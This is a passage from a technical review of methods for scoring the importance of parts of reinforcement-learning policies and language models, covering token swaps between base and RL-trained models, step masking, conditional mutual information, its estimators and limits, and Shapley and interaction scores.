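Pouget and colleagues reran their experiments with a random action as the default and report that this had no effect on their conclusions, but their figures differ more than that suggests. The share of steps that the policy had to control rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole and from 42% to 96% in Pong. In three games where pruning had worked, the pruned policies no longer reached 90% of the original performance. In Phoenix, pruning worked better, and the share fell from 97% to 71%. These figures measure how well pruning works and don't show how much the ranking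 of the states changed.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, study a related choice, how large a perturbation to use. They score the features of a state, such as a car's position, rather than the decision made in that state. Their method learns how the features affect one another, changes one feature by an amount $\delta$, lets the others respond, and divides the resulting change in the action by $\delta$.

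One test policy drives a car towards an obstacle, accelerating fully until a certain point and then braking fully. Far from that point, changing the position by a small amount $\delta$ doesn't alter the action, so position scores zero. Within $\delta$ of the point, the action switches, and the score is the size of the change in action divided by $\delta$. Doubling $\delta$ therefore makes the stretch of road with a nonzero score about twice as long and halves the peak score. A very small $\delta$ can miss the switch. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores computed with different values of $\delta$.

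They also measure the change in expected return, which can detect an effect even when the action stays the same but can favour features that the policy ignores. In their example, the reward is $100 S_2 + a S_1$, and the best action $a$ is 1 or −1, depending only on the sign of $S_1$. Away from $S_1 = 0$, where the action flips, $S_2$ scores 100 and $S_1$ scores 1.

The same method can score earlier moments by changing a past feature or action and following the effects forward. In a game of blackjack, past actions mattered more the closer they were to the final decision. The player's hand mattered about equally at every step, because an extra point early on stays in the total until the end.

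### The tokens that reinforcement learning changed

In a language model, every token is a decision, and a natural default is the token that the model would have written before reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one with a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. At each position in the trained models' responses, the study measured the divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the base model's. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Changes in behaviour are therefore sparse, like changes in stored weights, but neither kind of sparsity implies the other.

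They then swapped tokens between the models wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, and continued the response from the new token. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Swap | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's tokens into the base model | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | Over 25% |
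| Base tokens into SimpleRL | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO's tokens into the base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | Over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

With enough swaps, the mixture is almost certain to recover the trained model's accuracy, because it then differs from that model only where the two models nearly agree. The informative result is how few swaps are needed. Even a small number doesn't imply that any single token is decisive. If the 29 swaps that erased SimpleRL's gain had equal proportional effects, each would have lowered the success rate by only about 4% of its value before that swap.

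Divergence scores a position without regard to which token the base model actually chose there. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, instead score the chosen token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far:

$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They replaced the base model's token only when this difference was strongly negative, meaning training had made the token much less likely. In three pairs of models, replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model. Selecting positions by divergence took more replacements, selecting by entropy took more still, and random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly.

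Part of this advantage comes from skipping replacements that would hardly change the text. Suppose the base model gives "so" and "but" a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. The difference in log probability is +0.64 for "so" and −2.30 for "but". A rule based on divergence redraws the token in both cases, although redrawing "so" usually gives "so" again. The signed rule keeps "so", which saves a replacement whether or not the rule is better at finding the positions that matter for reasoning.

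Huang and colleagues also took the trained DAPO model and, at selected tokens, pushed its probabilities further in the direction that training had moved them. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 52.50% to 55.31% when they did this at 5.2% of tokens, and to 55.10% at 20% of tokens. With 30 problems and 32 attempts at each, a gain of this size could be partly chance.

They trace the sparsity to the policy gradient. The size of a token's gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so with the same reward signal, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a gradient 90 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. When they kept unlikely tokens out of the training rollouts, the model learned much less. This result supports their explanation, but excluding these tokens also reduced exploration in general, which could have slowed learning by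 itself.

A large change in a token's probability doesn't show that the token helped produce the answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities shift when a model receives information it would not normally have. The largest shifts were mostly at replaceable words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", not at steps specific to the problem. Training causes different shifts, but the same caution applies to any ranking not checked by intervention.

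### Masking steps of the reasoning

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, score whole steps of a written solution. They replace a step with padding tokens of the same length, keep the rest of the solution, and measure how much the log-probability of the final answer falls:

$$I(s_k) = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s_k})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $r$ the reasoning, $r_{-s_k}$ the reasoning with step $s_k$ masked, and $a$ the answer. In one example, the problem is to find how many of 36 buffet dishes a person who avoids mango can eat. The step that calculates a sixth of 36 scored 806, and the step that adds up the mango dishes scored 646. The last calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, scored only 102.

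Khandoga and colleagues attribute the low score to the final subtraction being mechanical. Redundancy is at least as likely an explanation, because the next sentence repeats that the person can eat 28 dishes, so masking either statement leaves the answer visible in the other. More generally, the method keeps all the text that followed from a step, so it can't show what the model would have written without that step. Swapping a token and letting the model continue does show this.

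The scores also seem too large. A fall of 806 in log-probability would divide the answer's probability by about $10^{350}$, which is hardly plausible for a two-digit number, so the scores may be on a different scale from the formula. Longer steps also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.56. This could be because they contain more reasoning, or because masking them inserts more padding, which doesn't normally appear in the middle of a model's input. Masking unimportant passages of the same length would help separate the two effects.

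The strongest evidence for the scores comes from using them in training. Khandoga and colleagues used the scores to give some tokens up to eight times the weight of others in the policy gradient, and compared the results with equal, random and inverted weights. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | By importance | Equal | Random | Inverted |
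|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

Weighting by importance performed best and inverted weighting worst for all three models, although the gain over equal weights was statistically significant for only one. The scores therefore seem to contain some useful information. Weighting steps by their length might capture part of that information without masking, but Khandoga and colleagues don't report that comparison. The method didn't consistently help on programming problems. Its rules for finding steps detect arithmetic but miss the loops and conditions that a program depends on.

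## Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information measures how much information, in bits, one variable (such as a neuron's activity) provides about another (such as the action) beyond what a third variable already provides. It requires only recordings of an undisturbed policy, unlike masking a reasoning step or overriding a decision, which show how a policy responds to interference.

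### Definitions

For an action $A$ with probabilities $p(a)$, the entropy, or uncertainty, is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

A policy that pushes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.47 bits, and with 1 and 0 it is zero. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once we know a component's activity $C$. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines mutual information as the difference between the two:

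$$I(C; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

Conditional mutual information is the same difference when we already know a third variable $S$:

$$I(C; A \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid C, S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s, c)}{p(a \mid s)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

Suppose the pole in CartPole leans left half the time and right half the time, and the policy always pushes towards the lean. A neuron that is 1 when the pole leans right and 0 when it leans left then provides 1 bit of information about the action, which is enough to determine it completely.

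### The zero-score trap

A neuron and an action can share information simply because both depend on the state. Conditioning on the state controls for this, but it also makes the score useless. The network computes the neuron's activity from the state, so $c = f(s)$ for some fixed function $f$. Once the state is known, the activity adds no information, so $p(a \mid s, c) = p(a \mid s)$. The ratio in the formula is therefore always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and every neuron gets a score of 0.

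Every neuron, attention head and layer of an ordinary network therefore scores zero, including those the policy needs in order to act. Even the unconditional mutual information is zero for a trained weight, because the weight is a constant and has no entropy.

The exception is a policy with a source of randomness inside it. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) studies policies that receive a random input $w$, drawn independently of the state. There the conditional information is the average KL divergence between the action probabilities for one value of $w$ and the probabilities averaged over all values:

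$$I(W; A \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{s, w}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid s, w)\, \|\, p(a \mid s)\big)\right]$$

The score is high if different draws of the random input lead to different actions in the same state. It applies to that input, not to trained parts of the network, but an experimenter can score a neuron the same way by setting its activity at random.

### Conditioning on less than the full state

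We can avoid the trap without interfering by computing $I(C_i; A \mid C_{-i})$, which conditions on the other components of the same layer, $C_{-i}$. This can detect neurons that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent neurons are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy pushes right exactly when they differ. Each neuron alone provides no information about the action, but provides 1 bit once we know the other. If the two neurons are instead identical copies, each may provide 1 bit alone but provides nothing once we know the other.

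The conditional score can also be zero for a less obvious reason. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that in networks with invertible activation functions, such as the sigmoid, a single neuron almost always has a different value for every input. Given 1,000 distinct recorded states, such a neuron identifies the state exactly and provides about 10 bits of information about it. Any other neuron therefore determines the activity of the neuron being scored, so the conditional score is again zero. ReLU neurons output exactly zero for many states, which weakens the effect for a single neuron, but a whole layer may still distinguish nearly all the states.

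The usual remedies are to divide activity into a few bins or to add noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds Gaussian noise to each hidden layer and finds that small amounts hardly affect an image classifier's accuracy. Both remedies give nonzero scores, but those scores depend on the bin width or the amount of noise, which the analyst chooses.

We can also condition on only part of the state. If we condition on which way the CartPole pole leans, a neuron that tracks only this direction has a score of zero, while one that tracks how fast the pole is falling can still score above zero. The score shows what kind of action-relevant information a neuron carries, but not whether the policy gets the information from that neuron, since another neuron may carry it too.

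### Setting the component at random

To measure influence directly, the experimenter overrides the component in a given state, setting it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the policy pushes right with probability $p_0$ in one case and $p_1$ in the other, the score for that state is

$$I(C; A \mid S = s) = h\left(\frac{p_0 + p_1}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_0) + h(p_1)}{2}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$. With $p_0 = 0.9$ and $p_1 = 0.1$, the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy under either setting is 0.47 bits, so the component scores 0.53 bits. With 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The entropies under the two settings are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.675, so the score is only 0.05 bits.

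| Probability of pushing right, component at 0 | Component at 1 | Difference | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional mutual information depends on both the size of a change in probability and where it falls between 0 and 1. A 20-percentage-point change yields nearly four times as many bits next to certainty as it does around 0.5.

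When a component has two equally likely settings, this score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, as Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *ReSteer*, a study of robot policies. They also use a standard inequality under which the score, in nats, is at least half the square of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Therefore, if a component scores 0.01 bits in some state, switching it changes the probability of pushing right by at most 12 percentage points.

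An experimenter can calculate all of this from the policy's action probabilities. Each recorded state requires two passes through the network, one per setting, but no new rollouts. In a language model, each pass gives the probability of every possible next token. Some robot policies produce movements without giving their probabilities, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the entropies from sampled movements.

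The overall score averages over states, which can hide rare but important effects. A component that scores 0.53 bits in one state out of a hundred and zero elsewhere averages only 0.005 bits.

The score also depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting. If the component is 0 in 99% of draws instead of 50%, the score for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 falls from 0.53 to 0.025 bits, even though switching the component has the same effect. As with ablation, a setting that never occurs in normal operation may put the network into an unfamiliar state.

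Each setting must be compared with the true average over settings. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) scores each token written by a model that sees images, using the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the image and its text-only probabilities. It interprets the score as the exact number of bits the image contributes, which is correct only if the text-only probabilities equal the average over all images that could accompany the text. Running the model without an image does not guarantee this. Any other reference inflates the average score. For example, comparing both settings of the 0.9/0.1 component with setting 0 would give a score of 1.27 bits, although a component with two equally likely values can provide at most 1 bit.

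*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) uses random interventions to choose neurons for removal. It feeds Gaussian noise into a network's input, measures the information between this noise and activity later in the network, and combines the measurements into a score for each neuron. Because the noise enters at the input, the score reflects how well information passes through the network on artificial data and does not isolate the effect of setting one neuron.

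### Information about the action is not importance for the return

A component that only chooses between "therefore" and "so", as in the earlier example, can provide a full bit of information about the next token but none about whether the answer is right. To measure its information about the return, the experimenter has to repeatedly set the component, run the policy to the end and record the result.

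If the experimenter randomizes a component for a single decision, and the component can affect the future only through the chosen action, then it cannot provide more information about the return than about that action. A low action score therefore rules out a high return score, although the return score can still be low when the action score is high. This limit does not hold for a typical transformer, because attention lets later tokens use the component's earlier activity directly.

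Even information about the return is an incomplete measure of importance, because it ignores the direction and size of an effect. A component that raises the return from 0 to 1 scores 1 bit, and so does one that lowers it from 100 to 0. Ablation measures the difference in average return, which includes both direction and size.

In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) use the conditional mutual information $I(A; Z \mid S)$ to measure how much information a policy's actions provide about the return $Z$, given the state $S$. They argue that learning is hard when this quantity is small, and that rare rewards are only a symptom. Adding 1 to every reward would make rewards frequent without making the task easier to learn.

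They also propose two ways to score a single step, which differ greatly in what they condition on. Suppose a policy picks up a key at step 3 half the time. The key opens a door at step 50, where the only reward is, and the policy succeeds exactly when it has the key. If we condition on every other step of the episode, the score for step 3 reduces to the uncertainty of the reward at step 3. That reward is always zero, so picking up the key gets a score of zero.

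If we condition only on the steps before it, the score compares the probability of the action once we know the return with its probability under the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{h(a \mid s, Z)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

where $h$ is the probability in hindsight. After a success, we can be certain that the policy picked up the key, so the ratio is 1/0.5 and the score is 1 bit. This is the better measure for delayed effects. The paper is theoretical, however, and leaves open how to use either score in a learning algorithm.

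### What studies in reinforcement learning have scored

Reinforcement learning researchers often use mutual information, but seldom to rank the parts of a policy. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) measure when a robot's actions can affect an object. Their score is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state, given the current state, so it is zero when the object is out of the robot's reach. They calculate it for actions drawn uniformly at random, so it does not depend on which actions the policy usually takes.

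Estimating the score involves training a network to predict the object's next position as a normal distribution, then comparing its predictions across 64 random actions. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the score ranked a state where the robot had influence above one where it had none 97% of the time. A method based on a transformer's attention weights did so 46% of the time, no better than chance. This is good evidence that conditional mutual information can detect influence, but the score depends only on the situation, so it would be the same for any policy.

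Chen and colleagues measured the information between a robot's instruction and its action, given the state. They tested policies trained mainly on demonstrations, three of which completed over 90% of tasks when the instruction stayed fixed. When the instruction changed partway through, their success scores were between 0.25 and 0.40. Across models and training methods, the information score correlated with success at switching tasks (correlation 0.74).

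The proof that a low score rules out reliable switching assumes that a policy able to switch must act differently under the two instructions. This assumption fails in states where both tasks begin with the same movement, such as reaching for the same bowl. A high score does not guarantee success either, since the policy may respond to the new instruction with the wrong movement. The score applies to an input, but the same calculation would work for a neuron.

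In *Policy Information Capacity* (2021), Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues measure the mutual information between all of a policy's weights and its return. They draw many sets of random weights, run each untrained policy for several episodes, and compare the overall spread of returns with the spread within each set. The information is high if different weights reliably produce different returns. A variant that replaces the return with a measure of near-optimality predicted how well learning algorithms do on a task, and did so better than the alternatives they tried. These measures score the task, but randomizing one layer of a trained policy with the others fixed would give a score for that layer. This would require many rollouts.

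*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* uses the measure as a training penalty. An agent that sees objects whose colour is correlated with their size may encode both in one feature, and then fail when the correlation changes. The method penalizes information shared between each feature and all the others, given that feature's previous value and the previous action. Correlated features can still count as separate if these conditioning variables explain the correlation. When the correlations changed after training, agents trained with the penalty earned on average 77% more return than agents trained without it. The penalty only measures overlap between features, so it would be just as low for a feature that the policy ignores.

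*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* scores whole representations, the sets of features that a policy (the actor) or critic computes from the screen. It uses a collection of video games with many levels to compare agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents that have separate ones. All four quantities it uses as scores are unconditional.

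| Information between the representation and | Change in the actor's | Change in the critic's |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the training level | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| The action, given two consecutive representations as input | +23% | −48% |
| The next representation | −96% | +324% |

Separate actors thus keep less information about which level they are in. This can matter for return, because the study proves that the gap between an actor's average return on training levels and on all levels is at most $\sqrt{2 D^2 I / n}$, where $D$ is the range of possible returns, $I$ is the first quantity in the table, in nats, and $n$ is the number of training levels. With 200 levels, $I$ cannot exceed 5.3 nats, so the gap is at most 23% of $D$. The bound cannot be used to determine which features to keep.

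*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) scores individual neurons using the mutual information between each neuron and the branches of a decision tree that describes the policy's behaviour. A neuron scores well if it matches one branch and no others. Such a neuron is easier to interpret, but not necessarily more important.

| Study | What gets the score | Is it a component of the policy? |
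|---|---|---|
| Seitzer and colleagues | A situation | No |
| Chen and colleagues | An instruction's influence in a state | No, an input |
| *Not All Tokens See Equally* | One token's dependence on the image | Yes, a decision |
| Arumugam and colleagues | One step's information about the return | Yes, a decision |
| Furuta and colleagues | A task | No |
| *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* | Overlap between features | Yes, but not for importance |
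| *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* | A whole representation | Yes, but not its parts |
| *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* | A neuron's match with one branch | Yes, but not for importance |

### Do information scores predict the effect of removal?

No published study seems to have ranked the neurons of a reinforcement learning policy by conditional mutual information and then removed them to measure the lost return. The closest direct test used image classifiers. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reduced each neuron's activity to one bit, such as on or off, and calculated its information about the image's class. It set neurons to zero in order of their scores and tracked the error rate, averaging over 35 or 50 networks for each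 dataset.

Ranking all the neurons of a network together failed. In networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, removing the neurons with the least information did more damage than removing random ones. Most of the low-ranked neurons were in the first layer. Each provided little information individually, but the second layer depended on the general features they detected, which it combined into evidence for a class.

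Ranking neurons within a single layer worked much better. In networks with ReLU activations, removing low-scoring neurons generally did less damage than removing random ones, and removing high-scoring neurons did more. Scores were only weakly related to damage in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalization.

Even within a layer, redundancy limited what the scores could predict. In the fourth hidden layer of a network for colour photographs, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, highest scores first, to destroy its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. These scores were unconditional, so two copies of the same neuron would both have ranked high.

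Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, do condition on other neurons. For each neuron $V$, they find the subset $V'$ of its layer that makes the neuron most informative about a chosen variable $M$:

$$\mathcal{F}_M(V) = \max_{V'} I\big(M; X(V) \mid X(V')\big)$$

where $X$ stands for activity. Taking the maximum finds neurons that are informative only in combination, and gives redundant neurons credit as well, since the subset can be empty. But a layer of 64 neurons has $2^{63}$ subsets to check for each neuron, so the exact score is feasible only for small layers.

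One study trained classifiers on biased data and scored each connection by the information it carried about a protected attribute, such as gender. Removing higher-scoring connections reduced the bias in the output more. Each score is the neuron's information multiplied by the size of the connection's weight, so the weights alone may explain part of this result.

Venkatesh and colleagues also give two examples in which the amount of information a neuron carries does not match the effect of removing it. A neuron can be highly informative but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it has no effect. Another neuron can act as a gate that passes or blocks a different neuron's signal. The gate may provide no information about that signal, but removing it changes how the output depends on the signal.

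The nearest case in reinforcement learning is neuron 54 of the Pong player. Removing it hurt the agent, although its activity alone hardly distinguishes the actions. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports the average activity of the three active neurons for each action. The averages for "up" and "down" are 127.3 apart, while those for "down" and "stay" are only 20.5 apart. Neuron 54 might help the other two neurons distinguish "down" from "stay".

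Conditional mutual information would test this. Eight bins per neuron and three actions give only 1,536 combinations, few enough to count in recorded games. If neuron 54 provided substantial information about the action given the other two neurons, that would support its having a role in combination with them. If it provided almost none, the constant-level explanation would become more likely, although the other two neurons might also duplicate its information.

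### Estimating information from samples

When the probabilities are unknown, the simplest method is to sort the data into bins and count. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) shows that for two variables with $k$ values each, counting takes on the order of $k^2$ samples, and the best possible method takes on the order of $k^2 / \ln k$. For 1,000 values each, that is about a million samples for counting and 145,000 for the best method.

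Counting tends to overestimate information when there are too few samples. Furuta and colleagues use more bins than they have episodes for each set of weights, which makes this error likely. Suppose the returns are pure noise, spread evenly over 100 bins, and each set of weights gets 10 episodes. The true entropy is 6.6 bits for every set, but 10 episodes can fill at most 10 bins, so the estimate for a set cannot exceed 3.3 bits. The overall entropy, estimated from all sets together, is close to the correct 6.6 bits. The estimated information between the weights and the return is therefore at least 3.3 bits, although the true value is zero. Furuta and colleagues acknowledge an approximation error and recommend large samples to reduce it.

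Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. For each data point, they find the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour in both variables together and count how many points lie within that distance in each variable separately. If the variables are related, points that are close in one tend to be close in the other, and the counts are low. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* uses this method.

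Seitzer and colleagues avoided the nearest-neighbour estimator because it scales badly to many dimensions. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a cube of side 1, a smaller cube that contains one point on average has a side of 0.1 in three dimensions and 0.9 in 64. Nearest neighbours in a 64-neuron layer can therefore differ by almost the full range of activity, which blurs the relationship the estimator is meant to detect. Conditioning on a continuous state makes this worse, because the data usually contain each exact state only once.

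Learned estimators train a network $f$ to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones. The best-known, MINE, maximizes

$$I(X; Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x, y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{f(x, y)}\right]$$

The better the network separates the two kinds of pair, the higher this lower bound. *HiMaCon* (2025), a method for finding reusable concepts in robot data, extends MINE to conditional information by combining four estimates:

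$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = I(X; Y) + I(XY; Z) - I(X; Z) - I(Y; Z)$$

The identity is exact, but errors in the estimated terms can be larger than the conditional information itself. If the four terms are 3.0, 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9 bits, the conditional information is 0.1 bits, and underestimating the second term by 5% makes it negative. Subtracting lower bounds also does not give a lower bound. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a more direct approach that shuffles only between points with similar values of $Z$, so that a single classifier can estimate the conditional information.

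No estimator can guarantee a large value from a modest sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that produces a lower bound which is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that with $N$ samples, where $N$ is at least 50, the bound will almost always be at most

$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

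For 1,000 samples, the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related limit of $\ln N$ for lower bounds on the KL divergence and concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the information.

This is because a sample can easily miss rare events. Suppose we want a lower bound on the KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from another distribution $q$, and we have $N$ samples from $q$. If we replace $q$ with a mixture that draws from $p$ with probability $1/N$ and from $q$ otherwise, the divergence of $p$ from the mixture is at most $\ln N$, however large its divergence from $q$ is. But with probability at least one in four, $N$ samples from the mixture include no draws from $p$, and then they look exactly like samples from $q$. A method that is almost always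 correct must also give a valid bound for the mixture, so it cannot give a bound much larger than $\ln N$ in either case.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The resulting estimate has no guarantee, but it was more accurate than the lower bounds in their synthetic experiments.

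The theorem matters for whole representations, which can share many bits with each other or with the state. It hardly matters for one component and one action, because a choice among four actions has at most 2 bits of entropy and one among 150,000 tokens has at most about 17. The theorem also concerns methods that have only samples, whereas an experimenter who randomizes a component can read the exact action probabilities from the network. For a component with two settings, the score in each state is between 0 and 1 bit, so the average over 1,000 independently chosen states has a standard error of at most 0.016 bits.

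## When scores for parts do not add up

Even exact scores for every component do not determine what happens when several components change at once. Two small policies, each with two components, show why. Each policy chooses action 0 or 1 and earns a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one.

In the copying policy, both components hold the same random bit. The policy takes action 1 if either component is 1, and the right action is to match the bit. In the exclusive-or policy, the components are independent random bits. The right action is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, and the policy always takes it. In both policies, removing a component means setting it to 0.

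| Policy | Intact return | One removed | Both removed | Sum of the two single losses | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The copies are redundant, because either can replace the other. The exclusive-or bits are synergistic, because neither is useful alone, so losing one reduces the policy to guessing. Adding up the losses from removing each component separately underestimates the loss from removing them together when they are redundant, and overestimates it when they are synergistic.

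Larger networks show both errors. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second-pass contributions of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For sets of adjacent layers, the joint effect was 15% to 33% of the sum of the single effects. For layers spaced apart, it was 96% to 103%, so the single effects did add up. The opposite error occurs when backup components become active after a removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews this phenomenon, called self-repair.

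The same problem affects learning. Jia and colleagues trained each of 18 robot-policy layers alone, and in most cases this raised the success rate by roughly 40 points. Those gains would sum to about 720 points on a 100-point scale, so they must overlap. The many successful random masks are another example of this redundancy.

### Information depends on the order of counting

The information scores of the two policies also fail to add up.

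| Information about the action | Copying | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| One component alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One component, given the other | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both components together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Adding the unconditional scores gives 2 bits for the copying policy and 0 for the exclusive-or policy. Adding the conditional scores gives 0 and 2. The correct total is 1 bit in both cases, and the chain rule shows how to reach it:

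$$I(C_1, C_2; A) = I(C_1; A) + I(C_2; A \mid C_1)$$

Each component gets credit only for what it adds to the components already counted. The first component counted gets the whole bit in the copying policy, and the last gets it in the exclusive-or policy. The shares always add up to the correct total, but they depend on the order of counting, which nothing in the network determines. Conditioning each neuron on all the others amounts to counting every neuron last.

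Subtracting the unconditional score from the conditional one gives −1 bit for the copying policy and +1 bit for the exclusive-or policy, so here a negative difference indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates synergy. But the two can cancel when a policy has both. Suppose a policy sets one bit of a two-bit action by copying and the other by exclusive-or, and each of its two components holds a copy of the shared bit and one input to the exclusive-or. Each component alone provides 1 bit about the action, and the pair provides 2. A policy whose components each control one bit independently would give the same figures.

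Partial information decomposition is meant to separate redundancy from synergy by splitting the total information into four parts, one redundant, one synergistic and two unique. Only three quantities are measured, so they cannot determine all four parts. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) explains that the analyst therefore has to add a definition of redundancy, and that the literature contains many competing ones.

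### Shapley values

Shapley values remove the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. Let $v(S)$ be the return when only the components in the set $S$ are active. For $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all components. The bracket is what the component adds to $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components of $S$ come before it.

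In the copying policy, the return is 0.5 with no components active. Adding the first copy raises it to 1, and adding the second changes nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so its average contribution is 0.25. In the exclusive-or policy, the first bit adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each bit also averages 0.25. In both policies, the values sum to 0.5, the difference between the intact return and the return with nothing active. The values are the same even though removing one component leaves the return unchanged in the copying policy and lowers it by 0.5 in the exclusive-or policy.

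Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply to reinforcement learning:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Linearity: if the return is a weighted sum of two quantities, so is each score.
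- Nullity: a component that adds nothing to any set scores zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Dividing the total equally among all components satisfies the other three but still gives a share to a component that contributes nothing.

None of the axioms requires that a removable component score zero. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this objection about collections of whole models, noting that a model the others can fully replace may still have a positive Shapley value because the method is meant to share credit, not to identify what can be removed. The same problem occurs in the copying policy, where each copy scores 0.25 although either one can be removed without loss.

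### Scoring pairs

An interaction score measures how much the effect of one component depends on another. With $T$ as the set of other components that are active, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i, j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the copying policy and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 for the exclusive-or policy. A negative score indicates redundancy, and a positive score indicates synergy.

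The sign is easy to misread when the experiment removes components instead of adding them. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) uses this formula for neurons in transformers, but states that a positive score means removing both neurons does more harm than the two single removals combined. Under the formula, a positive score means removing both does less harm than that, as the exclusive-or policy shows.

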